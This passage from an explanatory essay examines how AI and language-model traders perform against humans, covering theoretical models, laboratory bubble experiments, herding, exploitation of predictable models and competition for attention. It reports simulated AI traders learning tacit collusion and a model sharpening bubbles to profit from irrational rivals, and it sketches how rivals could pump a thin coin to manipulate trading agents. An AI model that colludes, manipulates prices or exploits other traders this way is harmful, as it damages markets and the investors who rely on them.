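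The AI traders receive no signals. Each one tries out rules for how much to buy at each price and gradually favours the rules that earn most. For example, if a price of $102 has been followed by an average payoff of $103, the AI learns to buy at $102. Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the AI traders learn the same strategy, which is the best one for a trader who sees only prices.

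The model's profit formula has a useful consequence. If traders buy in proportion to the gap between their forecast and the price, then

expected profit = (price's mean squared error − trader's mean squared error) ÷ 2γ

where γ measures how quickly trading costs rise with the size of a trade. A trader makes money only by being more accurate than the price, and the most accurate trader earns the most.

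The table applies this to a simple version of the model in which no human learns from prices. Humans make up 60% of the traders who aren't trading at random. The standard deviation is 1 for the asset's value and 0.1 for the random trading.

| Typical error in a human's signal | Human's mean squared error | AI's mean squared error | Who earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.028 | Human |
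| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | AI |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.996 | Human |

When signals are very accurate, a human learns more from her own signal than the AI learns from a price that random trading has distorted. When signals are very poor, humans hardly act on them, so the AI can learn almost nothing from the price. The AI wins at accuracies in between because the price combines many people's signals, and their separate errors cancel out. If random trading were six times as large, the AI would lose even in the middle row, with an error of 0.80.

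The full model gives the same pattern. With enough random trading, even the humans who ignore prices earn more than the AI. With little random trading, the AI beats them only when signal quality is in a middle range.

The most sophisticated humans always beat the AI. In the middle row, a person who combined her signal with the price would have an error of 0.09, slightly below the AI's 0.10. Sophisticated humans also trade less aggressively on their signals because they expect the AI to learn from the price, which leaves the AI less to learn. The AI traders also compete with each other, so each one's profit falls towards zero as their number grows.

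The best humans' victory follows almost directly from the assumptions, since they see everything the AI sees plus a private signal. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads company accounts and news, because that model has signals of its own. Dou and colleagues removed any information advantage the AI might have to study what it can learn from prices.

Another assumption favours the AI. The asset's value comes from the same distribution in every round, so the AI can keep learning until it has found the best strategy. In a changing market, that strategy might be out of date by the time the AI had learned it.

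The model also assumes that the best humans can work out how the AI will behave. Brunnermeier describes the opposite scenario, in which AI agents learn how people think but people can't reliably predict the agents. His example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. If trading went the same way, AI agents would exploit people's behaviour rather than the reverse.

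### Prices in laboratory markets

Language models have traded in experimental markets originally designed for people. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the researchers bought back every share for 14 units. A share's fundamental value, meaning its worth based on expected payments, therefore stayed at 14 units, the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05.

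People often pay far more than a share's fundamental value because they hope to sell at an even higher price, and then the price crashes. The average price across 19 human markets had a mean squared error of about 430 against the fundamental value, or a typical gap of about 21 units, which is more than the share was worth.

Markets made up of 20 copies of one language model did much better. The error was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-4o and 26 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. Some models, including Grok-2 and Mistral Large, still produced small bubbles.

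*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) later tested 14 models in an experiment with nearly the same design and got a less favourable result. On average, prices did rise above the fundamental value and then fall back. The error ranged from 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 to 114 for Llama 3.1 70B. A newer version of the same Llama model had an error of only 0.05, so a model's tendency to form bubbles can change greatly with an update.

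Like many human investors, the models also predicted that recent price rises would continue and were more likely to sell shares that had gained value since they bought them. But they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors typically do, according to Ouyang and Sui. This consistency can increase losses when a forecast is wrong.

These experiments support the view that language models can be more rational than people about prices. But anyone could calculate the asset's fundamental value from the instructions with one division. Real companies don't publish their future dividends, so a model that prices this asset correctly may still misprice Tesla. People and models also never traded in the same market, so the experiments don't show which would have made more money.

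### A correct price is not a profitable trade

In a market of irrational traders, knowing what a share is worth may not help for some time. If an investor bets against a share worth $14 when it costs $28, she may run out of money if the price rises to $56 before it crashes. To profit, she has to predict what the other traders will do next.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market that separates these two skills. Six participants repeatedly predict the price of an asset worth 60, and their predictions determine the price:

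price = (average prediction + 3) ÷ 1.05

Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for predicting the price accurately and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. If five of them keep predicting 200 and the sixth predicts 60, the asset's correct value, the price will be about 171, and the sixth will earn nothing despite understanding the asset best.

Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini kept the price at or very near 60 when all six participants were copies of the same model. Five of the 15 models formed bubbles, and four of those did so every time. In the original experiment, people formed bubbles in five of six markets. The bubbles tended to come from models of middling ability, which could project an accelerating trend but didn't rely on the asset's fundamental value.

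Saxena and colleagues then put either one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini both began by predicting 60, then switched to following the trend. Gemini explicitly reasoned about what the other participants would predict. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies in its market. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and earned 320, while the Qwen copies in its market earned 406.

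GPT-5 Mini and Gemini were both rational when they played with copies of themselves, but only Gemini benefited from irrational rivals. Gemini also made the bubbles sharper. The participants earned points for accurate predictions and didn't trade, so Gemini might have done worse if it also had to decide how much to buy and when to sell.

Henning and colleagues' mixed markets, where models did trade, give similar evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had priced the asset best in markets of their own, but they finished third and fifth of six when the models competed. Mistral Large came first with only 3% more than the last-placed model, so the ranking could easily be luck, but there is no sign that accurate pricing brought higher profits.

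### When many traders use similar models

If thousands of investors ask the same model what to buy, they will compete for the same profit. They may also sell at the same time. In the opening example, ten traders raised the price by 1%. If all ten later sell on the model's advice, they will push it down by about as much. Each of them might have planned for her own effect on the price but not for the other nine traders' effects.

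*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how AI could make markets less stable, which includes both this kind of herding and predictions that change what they predict. If a popular AI model forecasts that a share will rise, its users' buy orders can push the price up for a while, making the AI model look more accurate than it is.

Crowding gets worse as the models' decisions become more similar. In Alpha Arena, models from different companies behaved very differently under the same prompt, so they would not all have competed for the same trades. Copies of one model are more alike. Different companies' models could also make similar decisions because developers train on much of the same text, and the five models that traded regularly in Wang's backtest all favoured shares with good news.

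Traders who share a signal could keep more of the profit if they all bought less. Suppose that every $10,000 of buying still moves the price by 0.1%, but all orders go through at the final price. A single trader with the 1% signal would earn the most by buying $50,000 of shares, which leaves a gain of 0.5%, or $250. If ten traders have the signal and each buys the amount that earns her the most given what the others buy, each buys about $9,100 and earns about $8. If each bought only $5,000, each would earn $25.

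Reinforcement learners can learn to hold back in this way without communicating. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated AI traders kept their profits above the competitive level. At a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) explained that these traders learn to trade less aggressively against each other. But such restraint can break down, as the pricing agreements in Vending-Bench Arena often did.

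### Rivals who can predict a model

A rival can study a commercial model in a way that nobody can study a human trader. Anyone can pay for access, show the model a thousand invented headlines and record which ones make it buy. The rival can then trade just before the model's users do, or try to provoke them into trading.

Other traders could easily have exploited the agents on Hyperliquid, which often bought whichever assets their screen listed among the day's three largest gainers. Someone could have bought a thinly traded coin until it appeared on that list, waited for the agents to push the price higher, and sold to them. This would be illegal manipulation in many markets, but regulators would have to detect it before they could act.

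A firm can make its model harder to predict by keeping its prompts, data and holdings secret, since these also affect what the model does. Some randomness helps too, as it does when a poker player bluffs. Models already have some by accident, since they often make different choices when given the same situation twice. A firm that removed this randomness to make its decisions more consistent would also make them easier to predict.

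Human traders are predictable too, and many can be exploited in the same way because they buy whatever has just gone up. But a rival who finds a weakness in a popular model may be able to exploit every portfolio that model manages, rather than just one fund manager's.

### Information from relationships

Some valuable information never reaches a database. A fund manager may hear from a supplier that a retailer has started paying its bills late, or notice that a chief executive avoids a question he used to answer happily. Dou and colleagues call this "soft information" and treat it as something humans can acquire and AI can't. (Insider-trading laws forbid traders from using some of it.)

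Such information becomes more valuable when everyone has the same model. Suppose the price has a mean squared error of 9 and the model's forecast has an error of 5. A fund manager who combines that forecast with what she hears from her contacts has an error of 4. With γ equal to 1, the formula above gives a profit of 2 for trading on the model alone and 2.5 for the manager. If other traders adopt the model until the price's error falls to 5, trading on the model alone earns nothing, while the manager still earns 0.5, all of it from what her contacts tell her.

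This is the best argument that people will keep an advantage over models. Its weakness is that the manager can write down what her contacts say and give it to the model. If the model then makes better decisions than she does, the firm still needs her to gather information from suppliers, but not to choose the trades.

A person's contacts might also talk to an AI. A supplier could answer a model's email as easily as a person's, although he may tell the person things over lunch that he wouldn't put in writing. Contacts often share information because they trust someone or expect a favour in return, and a model that thousands of firms use has no obvious way to earn that trust or return the favour.

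People who adopt the same models will keep up more easily than people who don't, but they will not regain their earlier profits. If every fund has the same model, prices already reflect its forecast, so a manager can improve on the model only with information or judgement that it lacks.

### A lead can last while profits shrink

Language models could outperform the best humans without making much money. In the middle row of the table, which uses the simplified version of Dou and colleagues' model, the AI has a squared error of 0.10 and the humans 0.50. When AI makes up 40% of the non-random traders, each AI trader earns 0.032 and each human loses 0.168. If the number of AI traders rises tenfold, each earns 0.0015, a fall of 95%, and each human loses 0.1985. The gap between them is 0.20 in both cases.

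More competition makes the price harder for everyone to beat, but it doesn't make the less accurate trader more accurate. The price's error affects both traders' profits equally, so the more accurate trader's lead stays the same.

A sensible person would notice these losses and stop trading, then earn zero and trail the AI by only 0.0015. So a large lead lasts only if the losers keep trading, as many private investors do. Professional firms are more likely to stop or copy the winner.

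*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (2026) gives theoretical support for a more durable advantage. In its model, traders learn from data using decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple questions. Traders with more sophisticated algorithms keep an advantage despite competition, even in a busy market with little random trading. Whether this holds for language models depends on how long rivals lack access to the best ones. A firm that builds its own model might keep a lead, but one that rents the same model as its competitors probably won't.

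Shrinking profits also make the forecast harder to test. If competition halves a model's Sharpe ratio, it takes four times as long to show that the model has any skill. A superior model could give the first firm to use it an obvious advantage within a year, but the hundredth firm's advantage might be too small to distinguish from luck.

### Competition for attention

A good headline style, like a trading signal, loses its value as competitors adopt it. Suppose a news page shows ten headlines, each from a different publisher, and each reader clicks on one. If all ten are equally attractive, each gets 10% of the clicks. If one publisher finds a style that makes its headline twice as attractive, its share rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. When five publishers use the style, each of them gets 2 ÷ 15, or 13%. When all ten use it, each is back at 10%.

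A publisher that refused to copy the others' style would get only 5% of the clicks, so every publisher has to adopt it, although none gains in the end. Language models speed this up because a competitor's model can identify the style and produce a hundred versions of it on the same day. The profit then goes to whoever keeps finding new styles, if those styles stay new long enough to matter.

Publishers have one advantage over traders, which is that one publisher's gain need not be another's loss, because better articles can persuade people to read more. But investors' gains and losses relative to the market have to cancel out.

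Creators also adapt to ranking rules. Suppose a platform finds that viewers are glad to have watched 80 of the 100 videos that hold their attention for more than five minutes, so it starts promoting every video that passes that mark. Creators respond by stretching another 100 weaker videos until they pass it too, but only 20 of these satisfy viewers. Now half of the promoted videos are disappointing, compared with a fifth in the platform's original data.

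This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Brunnermeier summarises as saying that a proxy tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A language model might recognise padding that a simple viewing-time rule misses. But creators can test their videos on the same model and edit them until they pass. The platform's main defence is that it can change its rules without warning and see within days how creators respond.

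Both traders and publishers depend on people who supply fresh information. In the simplified trading model, the AI learns only from prices that human signals have moved. If half of the humans quit because they couldn't compete, the AI would lose their information, and its squared error in predicting the asset's value would rise from 0.10 to 0.31. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that people would eventually stop quitting, since research becomes more profitable when fewer people do it.

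News works similarly. A model can summarise a council meeting for millions of readers, but only if someone attended it or published a record. If readers stop visiting the local newspaper because the summary is enough, the paper may stop sending a reporter, and the model will have nothing to summarise. An AI agent could watch the meeting online and email the councillors questions. It would have more trouble getting a story that a councillor will tell only to a reporter he has known for ten years.
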